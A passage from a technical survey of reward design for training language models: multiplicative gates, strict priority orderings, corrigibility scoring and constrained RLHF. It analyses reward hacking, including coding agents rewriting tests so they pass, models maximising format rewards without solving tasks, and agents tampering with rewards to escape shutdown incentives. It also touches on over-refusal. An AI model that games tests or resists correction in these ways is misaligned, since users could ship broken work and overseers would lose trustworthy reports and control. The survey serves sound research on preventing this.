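
The best-known product in recent training concerns safety. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. For prompts that raise a safety issue, the reward is:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 if the response complies fully with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, can be high either because the response does what the user asked or because it declines some or all of the request while offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation.

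The method was designed to address a weakness in training models either to comply or to refuse. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded suspicious, although both requests were for the same information. The product scores what the response contains. A full set of specifications gets little or no reward because s is near zero, and a bare refusal gets little because h is low. A reply that withholds the figures but points to safety standards and the manufacturer's data can score well on both.

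In this formula, a safety policy can cancel the helpfulness term, which is where the user's wishes count. The formula uses the same arithmetic as I × T but puts the safety policy first instead of user intent. It is meant to stop a user's request from outweighing a rule that protects other people.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to comply or refuse and the other to give safe completions. They ran both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A model judge marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

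- On requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends, the safe-completion model was safer and slightly more helpful.
- On openly malicious requests, overall safety was similar, with a small decline for requests about illicit activity. The average helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point, mostly because the model offered alternatives where the other simply refused.
- On harmless requests, safety was similar and helpfulness rose slightly.

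Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's response more helpful in 30%. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

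These results favor the approach as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying, because the safe-completion model also learned from different worked examples. Those examples showed direct answers, partial answers within limits, and refusals with suggestions. Crediting the product itself would require comparing h × s with a weighted sum of h and s while holding everything else constant.

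A graded product also lets a high score on one measure compensate for a low score on the other, whenever both are above zero. A fully helpful response that is a borderline safety violation, with a safety score of 0.6, earns 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. This is a higher reward than the 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 for a fully safe response that is half as helpful. With intent in place of safety, an agent that finishes the job but partly departs from its instructions would score higher than one that follows them fully and does half the job.

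A product of positive helpfulness and safety scores, h and s, ranks responses exactly as an equally weighted sum of their logarithms does, because log(h × s) = log h + log s. The product therefore depends on proportional changes in the scores, while an ordinary sum depends on absolute changes. A response with a 40% lower safety score still ranks higher if its helpfulness score is more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as high. Safety becomes an absolute veto only when its score is zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as the score approaches zero.

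A designer can give safety more influence by raising its score to a power. With h × s², the borderline response earns 0.36 and loses to the safe one at 0.5. But a milder violation with s = 0.8 earns 0.64 and still wins, so the exponent has the same limitation as a weight. An absolute veto over partial violations requires a threshold below which the safety score counts as zero. Meta used a different kind of threshold for Llama 2 (2023). The reward was the safety score alone if the prompt was marked as sensitive or the response scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

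### Rewards that pay for conduct only after success

Many gates work in the opposite direction, rewarding good reasoning, efficient searching or brevity only when the task succeeds. They are meant to keep a model from collecting easy rewards for looking competent without solving anything.

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, gate credit for intermediate steps when training models to reason about images. A program compares the result of each step in a response with results from a checked solution to the same problem. The total reward is:

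R = 0.10 F + 0.25 C + 0.75 × C × P × (1 + 0.15 K)

F is 1 if the response has the required format, C is 1 if the final answer is correct, P is the share of steps whose results match the checked solution, and K is 1 if the final answer agrees with the last step. Because C multiplies P, matching steps earn no reward when the final answer is wrong.

| Response in the correct format | Reward | Reward without the gate on P |
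|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all steps match, consistent | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Correct answer by another route, no steps match | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Wrong answer, all steps match, inconsistent | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Wrong answer, no steps match | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without the gate, a model could score 0.85 by reproducing the expected steps and then reporting the wrong number, while a correct solution with unexpected steps would score only 0.35. The gate ensures that any correct answer in the right format scores higher than any wrong one. The format term is outside the gate, so a wrong answer in the right format still scores 0.10.

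The method raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 percentage points over the original models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the gated reward, the method includes supervised training on 5,000 examples and extra exercises in finding errors. Li, Sun and Zhao removed the extra exercises in separate tests but kept the gated reward in all of them, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

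*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record, gives more direct evidence of what happens without a gate. In its first example, a designer adds a small reward for correct formatting to help a model that can't yet solve the problems. The format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, because formatting is the only reward the model can earn. Verma recommends multiplying format by correctness, so that a well-formatted wrong answer scores no better than a badly formatted one.

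Verma ran into a more damaging version of the problem when training an agent to answer questions with a search tool. The reward added an accuracy score to a bonus for basing answers on retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that responses were being cut off and doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

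The replacement kept accuracy as the main term and gated the rest:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties)

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at zero to 0.73 at one. The gate F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an answer with an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. How much it improved accuracy is less clear, because two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall scores of 30.8% and about 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference.

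When an answer is completely wrong, the formula removes the penalties along with the bonus. The agent gets zero whether it made one careful search or 20 duplicate searches and several malformed calls. This may be acceptable for wasted searches, but it would be a serious flaw if one of the penalties were for deleting a user's files.

Verma addresses this problem in a later design for agents that operate websites. Terms for valid formatting, safety and endless loops always apply, while terms such as efficiency apply only once the agent succeeds or makes verified progress. Verma explains that format and safety "can't wait for success". An agent has to avoid unsafe actions even on runs where it fails.

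### Controlling length by multiplication

The most detailed analysis of a gate that puts the task first comes from work on response length. Reasoning models tend to write more as they train, which makes them slower and more expensive. Li, Lou and colleagues propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which multiplies the task reward R by a length factor S:

S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

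With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, a correct response of average length earns 0.75, one that is half as long earns 0.86, and one that is twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong response earns 0 at any length, so brevity cannot compensate for a wrong answer. When correctness is yes or no, this reward is equivalent to a gate that applies the length penalty only to correct responses.

Two propositions compare this product with the sum R + λS under GRPO. The first concerns the sum. The advantage starts from a response's reward minus the group mean, and for a sum this difference splits into two independent parts:

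(R − mean R) + λ(S − mean S)

The length part has weight λ whether or not the response is correct. If every response in the group fails, the first part is zero and length alone determines the advantages, however small λ is.

The second proposition does the same for the product. Writing S as its mean plus a deviation, multiplying by R and subtracting the group mean gives:

R(S − mean S) + (mean S)(R − mean R) − cov(R, S)

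The covariance term at the end is the same for every response in the group. The first term now multiplies the length deviation by R. R is zero for a wrong response, so its own length no longer matters, while the length of a correct response counts in full.

A group of four responses shows the difference. Two are correct and two are wrong, and each pair has a short response with S = 0.8 and a long one with S = 0.6.

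| Response | Advantage, R + S | Advantage, R × S |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Correct, long | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Wrong, short | −0.68 | −0.85 |
| Wrong, long | −1.02 | −0.85 |

Both rules score the short correct response highest. The sum also scores a short wrong response above a long wrong one, so on problems the model can't yet solve, it rewards giving up early. If all four responses were wrong, the sum would give the short ones 0.87 and the long ones −0.87, while the product would give all four zero.

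In training, the sum failed as this analysis suggests. For every λ that Li, Lou and colleagues tried, responses quickly got shorter and the task reward fell, while under the product the task reward kept rising. They then compared GR3 with ordinary GRPO, which has no length term, on two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. AIME 2024 is the difficult competition described earlier, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems.

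| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Average tokens | MATH500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
| | GRPO | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |
| | GR3 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| 7B | None | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| | GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| | GR3 | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

GR3 produced shorter responses and higher accuracy in every comparison in the table. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that the reward acts more directly on the steps that matter when responses are shorter. Even with 32 attempts at each problem, the accuracy gains on AIME were measured on only 30 problems, but the reductions in length are too large to be noise.

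Gating the length penalty on correctness was not enough by itself to preserve accuracy. An earlier method by Arora and Zanette (2025) also penalizes length only when the answer is correct, but it measures length in standard deviations from the group average. On easy problems, responses have similar lengths, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra words bring a large penalty. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, its MATH500 score fell from 83.9% to 76.0% with a weak penalty and to 60.5% with a stronger one. The gate kept correct answers from ranking below wrong ones within a group, but the model learned to skip steps it needed.

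The product also needs a weight. Li, Lou and colleagues present it as removing the coefficient λ, but α has a similar role. They choose the largest α for which a top-scoring response of average length almost always keeps an advantage of at least zero. In chat training, where a reward model gives graded scores and a shorter response can again compensate for a lower score, their α is only 0.00133. A response twice the average length loses about 0.1% of its reward compared with one of average length. They also tried hard gates in this setting, applying the length penalty only above a chosen reward threshold. Every threshold they tried gave worse results than ordinary GRPO and made the responses too short.

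### User intent as the secondary term

Putting the task first makes sense for length, because a short wrong answer is of little use. But if the secondary term is user intent, the same design becomes the task gate from the earlier comparison, T(1 + I)/2, which ranks rewriting the tests above failing honestly.

Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at a bug that it can't fix. In three it leaves the test files alone and fails, and in the fourth it rewrites them until they pass. The rules give these advantages:

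| Rule | Each honest failure | Rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task gate, T(1 + I)/2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product, I × T | 0 | 0 |
| Intent gate, I(1 + T)/2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The task gate gives only half the maximum reward for rewriting the tests, but GRPO removes differences of scale, so in a group with three failures the rewrite gets the same advantage as a full success would. Halving the reward again would change nothing here. Only the intent gate discourages the rewrite. The product gives the agent nothing to learn from, though partial credit can ease this problem.

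The task gate looks better on bugs that the agent can often fix. If two attempts are honest repairs, one rewrites the tests and one fails honestly, the advantages are 0.78 for each repair, −0.26 for the rewrite and −1.31 for the honest failure. Training now discourages rewriting the tests, though only a fifth as strongly as failing honestly. A task gate thus teaches an agent to respect instructions mainly where it can already succeed within them, and encourages it to break them on hard problems, where the temptation to do so is greatest.

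Keeping the intent term outside the gate, as Verma does with safety terms, would avoid part of this problem, since an agent that failed the task would still lose reward for breaking an instruction. But the intent term would then be one more term in a sum. To rank intent first, the designer must either give that term a larger weight or reverse the gate, so that the agent earns reward for completing the task only if it has followed the user's instructions.

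## The case for a strict order of priority

Gates and products score one rollout at a time. But developers release policies, and a policy may follow the user's instructions in most runs and break them in a few. Strict priority can rank policies, first by expected adherence to user intent and then, among those that tie, by expected task success.

### Two policies

Suppose a developer has trained two coding agents. Policy X always gets the tests to pass, but in 10% of runs it does so by rewriting them. Policy Y never edits the test files, but it repairs the program only half the time.

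| Rule | Policy X | Policy Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, intent compared first | 0.9 | 1.0 | Y |
| Weighted sum, 2I + T | 2.8 | 2.5 | X |
| Product, I × T | 0.9 | 0.5 | X |
| Intent gate with base credit, I(1 + T)/2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | X |

Only strict priority favors Y. The 2-to-1 sum and the intent gate both passed the priority test, but that test compared single outcomes. Here the rewards are averaged, and many full successes outweigh a few violations.

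The intent gate would favor Y instead if the gate's base credit were above 0.8, and the sum would favor Y if it gave intent a large enough weight. With a weight of w on intent and 1 on the task, X scores 0.9w + 1 and Y scores w + 0.5, so Y wins if w is greater than 5. But if X rewrote the tests in only 1% of runs, w would have to exceed 50, and at 0.1% it would have to exceed 500. In general, the ratio of the intent weight to the task weight must exceed the difference in task success divided by the difference in intent. The difference in intent can be arbitrarily small, so no finite ratio is large enough for every pair of policies.

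Whether Y is the better agent depends on the instruction. Here there is good reason to prefer Y, because when X rewrites the tests, they pass, and the user may release a broken program. When Y fails, the tests still fail, so the user knows the program needs more work. If the instruction were about naming variables, though, few users would give up half of their repairs to avoid a violation in one run out of ten. Strict priority suits instructions that the user would not want broken for any gain in task success.

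### The axiom that strict priority gives up

Decision theory can describe such a user precisely. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if they were maximizing the average of a single number, called utility.

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
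- **Independence:** mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Strict priority violates continuity. Continuity implies that the user would prefer a chance of an honest repair to a certain honest failure, even with some small risk of rewritten tests. The 2-to-1 sum scores an honest repair 3, an honest failure 2 and rewritten tests 1, which makes a risk of up to 50% acceptable. With a weight ratio of w, the acceptable risk is 1/w. A ratio of 100 lowers it to 1%, but no finite ratio lowers it to zero, as strict priority requires.

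*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what this means for reinforcement learning, starting from a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner showed that a person whose preferences satisfy the other three axioms still maximizes expected utility, but the utility may be a list of numbers compared in order, from first to last. Strict priority is therefore consistent with most of the usual standards of rational choice.

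Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues get a list of two with an axiom they call Safety First, which holds that one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. Safe outcomes have a utility of (0, u), where u is their ordinary value, and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). If rewriting the tests is the unsafe outcome and an honest repair is worth 1, policy X has an expected utility of (−0.1, 0.9) and policy Y has (0, 0.5). Y ranks higher because its first number is larger. All unsafe outcomes count as equally bad, as they do under the intent gate.

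For tasks with many steps, they also assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future. They prove that a finite problem with discounting, where later rewards count for less, always has a policy that is best from every starting state and never chooses at random. The same is true of ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward.

Constrained decision processes, in which an agent maximizes one score subject to a limit on another, can require a random choice between policies. Suppose the limit on violations is 5% and the developer has only policies X and Y. The best option is to choose between them at random with equal probability, which gives 5% violations and completes 75% of tasks. Under strict priority, the developer would use Y. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to independence, which constrained processes also violate. They acknowledge that goals that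 nobody would trade off against others may be uncommon in practice, and they don't propose a new training algorithm.

### Five scores with deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies an order of priority to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The setting is a game with one round. The assistant can act at once, which disables its off switch, shut itself down, or wait for a human to approve the action or turn it off. It can also send the human a message. Nayebi scores its conduct with five utility functions, or heads:

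1. **Deference** is 1 if the assistant waits, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
2. **Switch access** is 0 if the expected chance that the off switch works stays the same, and negative if it changes.
3. **Truthfulness** is 1 if every statement in the message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact** ranges from 0 to −1, and falls as the assistant changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals, which is a sign of effects that are hard to reverse.
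5. **Task usefulness** is the value of the result, between −B and B.

The first four heads describe what the people in charge allow, and the last is the task term. The assistant maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight is smaller than the one before it and three further conditions hold:

- W1: α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W2: α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W3: α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) α₅

In W3, c_min is a possible negative value of the low-impact score. The proof works only if it is the one closest to zero, which is the mildest violation. Theorem 1 states that under these conditions every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements, has no impact penalty, and maximizes task usefulness within those limits.

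The weights 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 1, with B = 1 and c_min = −1, satisfy all three conditions. W1 requires 6 > 3 + 1.25 + 1 = 5.25, W2 requires 3 > 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, and W3 requires 2.5 > 2. None of the conditions includes the second weight, because waiting never affects the switch. The table below shows why the conditions are enough. Each row assumes that the assistant meets the requirements in the rows above it.

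| Requirement | Lowest total if met | Highest total if broken | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Make only true statements | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Avoid lasting impact | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

In every row, the worst result that meets the requirement ranks above the best result that violates it, so no success at the task can make up for a violation.

Real systems would have to learn these scores, and training would not find the exact optimum. Theorem 2 limits the damage. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total for any possible history, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the policy falls short of the best achievable average. The probability that the assistant breaks one of the three requirements in the table is then at most

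(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where the Δs are the margins in the last column. With the weights above, the first factor is 3.33. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 3.33 × 0.05, or about 17%. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1%, the second factor would have to be no more than 0.003, on a total that can vary by more than 20 points. The bound also uses the worst error for any history, so a judge that is accurate on average may not be accurate enough.

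### How a weighted sum can be strict

Nayebi describes the heads as combined lexicographically, but the formula is a weighted sum with finite weights. Such a sum could not give strict priority for every pair of policies in the coding example, but it can in Nayebi's setup because the task score has a limit and a violation has a minimum size. With the weights above, breaking a requirement can raise the task part of the total by at most 2 points, while the mildest impact violation lowers the total by 2.5. If the mildest violation scored −0.1 instead of −1, it would lower the total by only 0.25, and α₄ would have to be above 20 to preserve strict priority.

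The proof also depends on which policies are available. It shows that if a policy sometimes breaks a requirement, replacing only the offending choices raises the total. The same change to policy X would produce an agent that makes honest repairs in 90% of runs and fails honestly in the other 10%. The 2-to-1 sum gives this agent 2.9, more than X or Y, and strict priority also ranks it first. A modest weight is therefore enough if the agent can always be sure of complying and can do so without changing its behavior elsewhere.

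This is true in Nayebi's game because the assistant can always wait, but it is less likely to be true of a language model. A training update that prevents violations in some runs can reduce task success in others, and the agent may not know whether an action will go against the user's wishes. The developer may then face a choice like the one between X and Y.

A weighted sum can also give one checklist of yes-or-no items strict priority over another, if the designer chooses the right weights. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to generate scientific ideas, uses five primary items and four secondary ones. If a response meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. A response that meets all the primary items therefore earns 5, but one that meets only three of them and all the secondary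 items earns 7. *EvoIdeator* calls this reward lexicographic, even though a response that misses two primary items can earn more than one that misses none. Giving each primary item 5 points and each secondary item 1 point would make the order strict, because all four secondary items together would be worth less than one primary item.

Nayebi also proves a result that seems to rule out the five-part sum. It concerns five criteria for corrigibility: shutting down when asked, not preventing shutdown, not causing it, passing these properties on to any new agents, and otherwise pursuing the task. Nayebi shows that no single reward can ensure all five in every environment that has the following features:

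- After shutdown, all rewards are zero.
- The agent can tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one.
- Some catastrophic states earn positive rewards.

The five-part sum is also a single reward. The two results are compatible because Theorem 1 concerns a different problem, in which the assistant is rewarded for waiting and cannot tamper with its reward. If the assistant could replace its total with a larger constant, it would have the same incentive to do so as any other agent that maximizes one number. Separating the heads makes each one easier to measure and test but doesn't remove that incentive.

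The guarantee is also much weaker for long tasks, because a violation now might lead to larger rewards later. Nayebi's theorem for several rounds requires each margin to exceed the largest possible effect on later rewards. With the weights above, the discount factor must be below 0.015, so the agent has to value the next round at less than 1.5% of the current one. Nayebi suggests that larger weights can raise the limit to one third when c_min is −1. But increasing α₄ forces the designer to increase the three weights above it too, and the conditions can't all hold at a discount factor of 0.1 or higher. For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards.

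### Algorithms that follow the order

Other researchers have tried to build strict priority into the learning algorithm. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LPPG-RL*, trace this work to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, who applied lexicographic optimization to reinforcement learning in 1998. In 2022, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues published a general framework with tolerances. In one version, the agent estimates the value of every action for the top objective, discards those that fall too far below the best, and repeats the process with the remaining actions for the next objective. This is practical only if the number of actions is manageable. A second version adjusts the policy directly, but Qiu and colleagues found it sensitive to its settings.

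Their own method works on gradients. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which changing the model's parameters improves that objective fastest. The algorithm computes one gradient per objective, then searches for the update closest to the lowest-priority gradient that doesn't, to a first approximation, make any higher-priority objective worse. In a two-parameter model with an intent gradient of (1, 0) and a task gradient of (−1, 1), following the task gradient would make the intent objective worse. Removing the part that opposes the intent gradient gives (0, 1), which improves the task objective and leaves the intent objective unchanged.

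This update doesn't improve intent either, so a model that starts with poor intent could stay that way. Qiu and colleagues therefore pick a random cutoff at each step and ignore all objectives below it. When the cutoff falls after the first objective, the model trains on that objective alone.

They tested the method in a simulation where an agent moves across a flat map. The agent's priorities are to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order. The table shows average returns over ten runs with different random seeds. All four methods kept the agent on the map.

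| Method | Obstacle (0 means no collisions) | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (2024) | −19 | 714 |
| Lexicographic PPO (2022) | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without the random cutoff | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, and its goal score was about 40% lower than the other methods' scores. In a version with two goals, it was again the only method to complete every objective. The agent earned more from whichever goal came first in the order, and this held when Qiu and colleagues swapped the goals. These are small problems, and training a language model this way would require a separate gradient for each objective over billions of parameters.

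Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, provide a guarantee about learning speed. They bound the regret, which is the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. For objective number i, the bound is proportional to

(1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1)) × √K

where K is the number of episodes and λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict. If λ is 2, the bounds for the first three objectives are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 7, so the guarantee weakens further down the order. Running four times as many episodes doubles the total bound and halves the average loss per episode. The result assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If that is only approximately true, the bound gains a term that grows in proportion to K, and the average loss may never reach zero.

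### Ordered objectives in language models

With GRPO, a developer can apply the order to the advantages. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, compute one advantage for the primary term and one for the auxiliary term. If the two have the same sign, they add them. If the signs differ, they shrink the primary advantage toward zero but never let it change sign:

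A = A_primary × [1 − tanh(α|A_auxiliary| / |A_primary|)]

Suppose intent is the primary term and a model makes four attempts to fix a bug. One fails honestly, one rewrites the tests, and two meet neither the intent term nor the task term. The attempt that rewrites the tests has an advantage of −0.5 on intent and 1.5 on the task. These add up to 1.0, the same total as for the honest failure. With α = 1, the formula gives −0.002 for the attempt that rewrites the tests and 1.02 for the honest failure, so the honest failure ranks higher.

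The method then centers and rescales the combined advantages within the group. The two worst attempts lower the average, so the rewritten tests get an advantage of 0.25 and the honest failure gets 1.31. Yuan, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that this step can change signs, though responses that the primary term favors still rank above those it disfavors. In this example, training still slightly reinforces the rewritten tests, whereas the intent gate would discourage them. In experiments on several models and domains, the method did best on the primary objective and remained competitive on the auxiliary one.

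Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, use the order of priority to decide which teacher a model should learn from. They first train a specialist teacher for each of several requirements. Each time the student model answers a problem, the method checks the answer against the requirements in order, from correctness first to conciseness last. The student then imitates the teacher for the first requirement that the answer failed. A further step, much like the one in LPPG-RL, removes any part of that teacher's correction that opposes a higher-priority teacher.

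With four specialists and a model of about 30 billion parameters, the student retained about 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and in correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. Choosing specialists at random worked less well, which suggests that the order itself contributed. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic and don't claim that it finds the best policy under the order. They put correctness first, so a developer who wanted to protect user intent would need to put a specialist in following instructions first instead.

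*SPA* (Self-Priority Alignment), by Huang, Wang and Zhang, puts harmlessness or honesty ahead of helpfulness and needs no human labels. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores each one on both aims, and uses them to write an improved response. The method discards the improved response unless it beats all the others on both scores. It also discards sets of responses whose scores vary too widely or provide too little information. It then pairs the remaining responses and trains the model to prefer the one that scores higher on harmlessness or honesty, or the more helpful one if those scores are equal.

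The order has less influence on training than this suggests. Suppose one response scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, while another scores 7 and 5. The order favors the first, but the method weights each pair by the difference between the two responses' total scores. Both totals are 12, so this pair has a weight of zero. The pairs with the most weight are those with the largest differences in total score, and the order usually ranks these the same way a simple sum would.

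The models improved on both aims. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. SafeRLHF and WildGuard are collections of safety-related prompts, and DPO is another way to train on the same kind of pairs.

| Prompts | Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | None | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| | SPA with DPO | 9.96 | 5.80 |
| | SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |
| WildGuard | None | 8.22 | 6.09 |
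| | Imitation of preferred responses | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| | SPA | 8.85 | 6.22 |

Under strict priority, the DPO version would rank first on SafeRLHF and the imitation-trained model would rank first on WildGuard, because both have higher harmlessness scores than the standard SPA model. To compare SPA with other methods, Huang, Wang and Zhang used a weighted average that counts harmlessness 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. Even at 20 to 1, the standard SPA model would still beat the DPO version on SafeRLHF, 9.77 to 9.76.

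### Small differences on the top term

The main practical objection to strict priority is that a tiny difference on the top term, which may be noise, can make the lower terms irrelevant. A lower term matters only when there is a tie above it, and exact ties are rare if scores are graded or come from a sample of runs. Few developers would give up 1.34 points of helpfulness for 0.06 points of harmlessness, especially when both scores come from a model judge.

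Suppose a developer tests two agents on 1,000 runs each. One follows the user's instructions in 996 runs and completes 40% of tasks, while the other follows them in 995 and completes 90%. Strict priority favors the first agent because of a single run, even though the standard error of each intent rate is about 0.2 percentage points, twice the difference between the two rates. The same can happen within a group of rollouts, where judge scores of 0.82 and 0.81 would decide the order regardless of the task term.

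The usual reply is to treat small differences as ties, but the developer has to define a tie carefully. Consider three agents and a tolerance of 5 percentage points on intent:

| Agent | Follows instructions | Completes task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 94% | 70% |
| C | 98% | 50% |

In pairwise comparisons, A ties with B on intent and wins on the task, and B does the same against C. But C is 8 points ahead of A on intent, so C beats A and the ranking is circular. Measuring the tolerance from the best available agent, as Skalse, Hammond and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Only B and C are within 5 points of the best intent score, and B beats C on the task.

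A tolerance also brings back some compensation. If the developer allows 10 points in the original example, policy X ties with policy Y on intent and wins because it always finishes the task. Training will tend to use up the whole allowance wherever violations help complete the task. Choosing a tolerance can be as hard as choosing a weight, but a tolerance is easier to interpret because it is the number of violations the developer will accept. It should be at least as large as the judge's errors in measuring intent.

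### Constraints with a threshold

Developers can also set a fixed limit on violations and maximize task success within it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the common form of this approach for language models, in which training pursues a primary objective and enforces other preferences as constraints. If helpfulness is the primary objective and harm is the constraint, the limit on harm still takes precedence, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for exceeding it.

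Once harm is within the limit, however, reducing it further is not rewarded. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that looks for a short path past an unsafe region. If the limit allows some time in the region, the agent cuts through it. A limit of zero leads to the same safe path as strict priority. But if every path carries some risk, strict priority selects the one with the least risk, while no path satisfies a limit of zero.

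Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to this approach. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which they call cost. It then works in two stages:

1. The method trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below the threshold. The estimate adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average.
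2. It tests the trained model on prompts it has held back and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns no model.

The first stage uses a weighted sum whose weight, λ, changes during training. The algorithm subtracts λ times the excess cost from the helpfulness reward, and raises λ while the cost is above the limit. The developer therefore chooses the acceptable level of harm, and the weight is determined during training.

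Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model that exceeds the threshold is at most δ, a number the developer chooses. With δ set to 10%, none of 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 trials would succeed only about 4% of the time. Every candidate passed its test, so these trials didn't show how the method behaves when it has to reject a model.

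The researchers also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a constraint but no final test, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In one trial at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It judged the response less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%. In these tests, the stricter treatment of harm did not make the model less helpful.

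The guarantee holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and it covers only harm as the cost model measures it. That model is trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the more harmful one. These comparisons don't establish where harm begins, so a threshold of zero has no fixed meaning. The limit also applies to the average cost over many responses, so many very safe responses can offset a seriously harmful one.

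## Do weights keep their intended rank during training?

In GRPO, converting rewards to advantages can cancel the weights a developer has set. Much of the argument for gates is based on this problem. Supporters of sums reply that the weights can adapt during training.

### How group normalization cancels a weight

Suppose that K of the n rollouts in a group earn a reward of w and the others earn nothing. The mean reward is wK/n, and the population standard deviation is w√(K(n − K))/n. Each rewarded rollout then has an advantage of

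(w − wK/n) / (w√(K(n − K))/n) = √((n − K)/K)

The advantage no longer depends on the weight w. If only one rollout in a group of four earns a reward, its advantage is √3 (about 1.73) with the population standard deviation and 1.5 with the sample standard deviation, whether the reward is 0.01 or 1.

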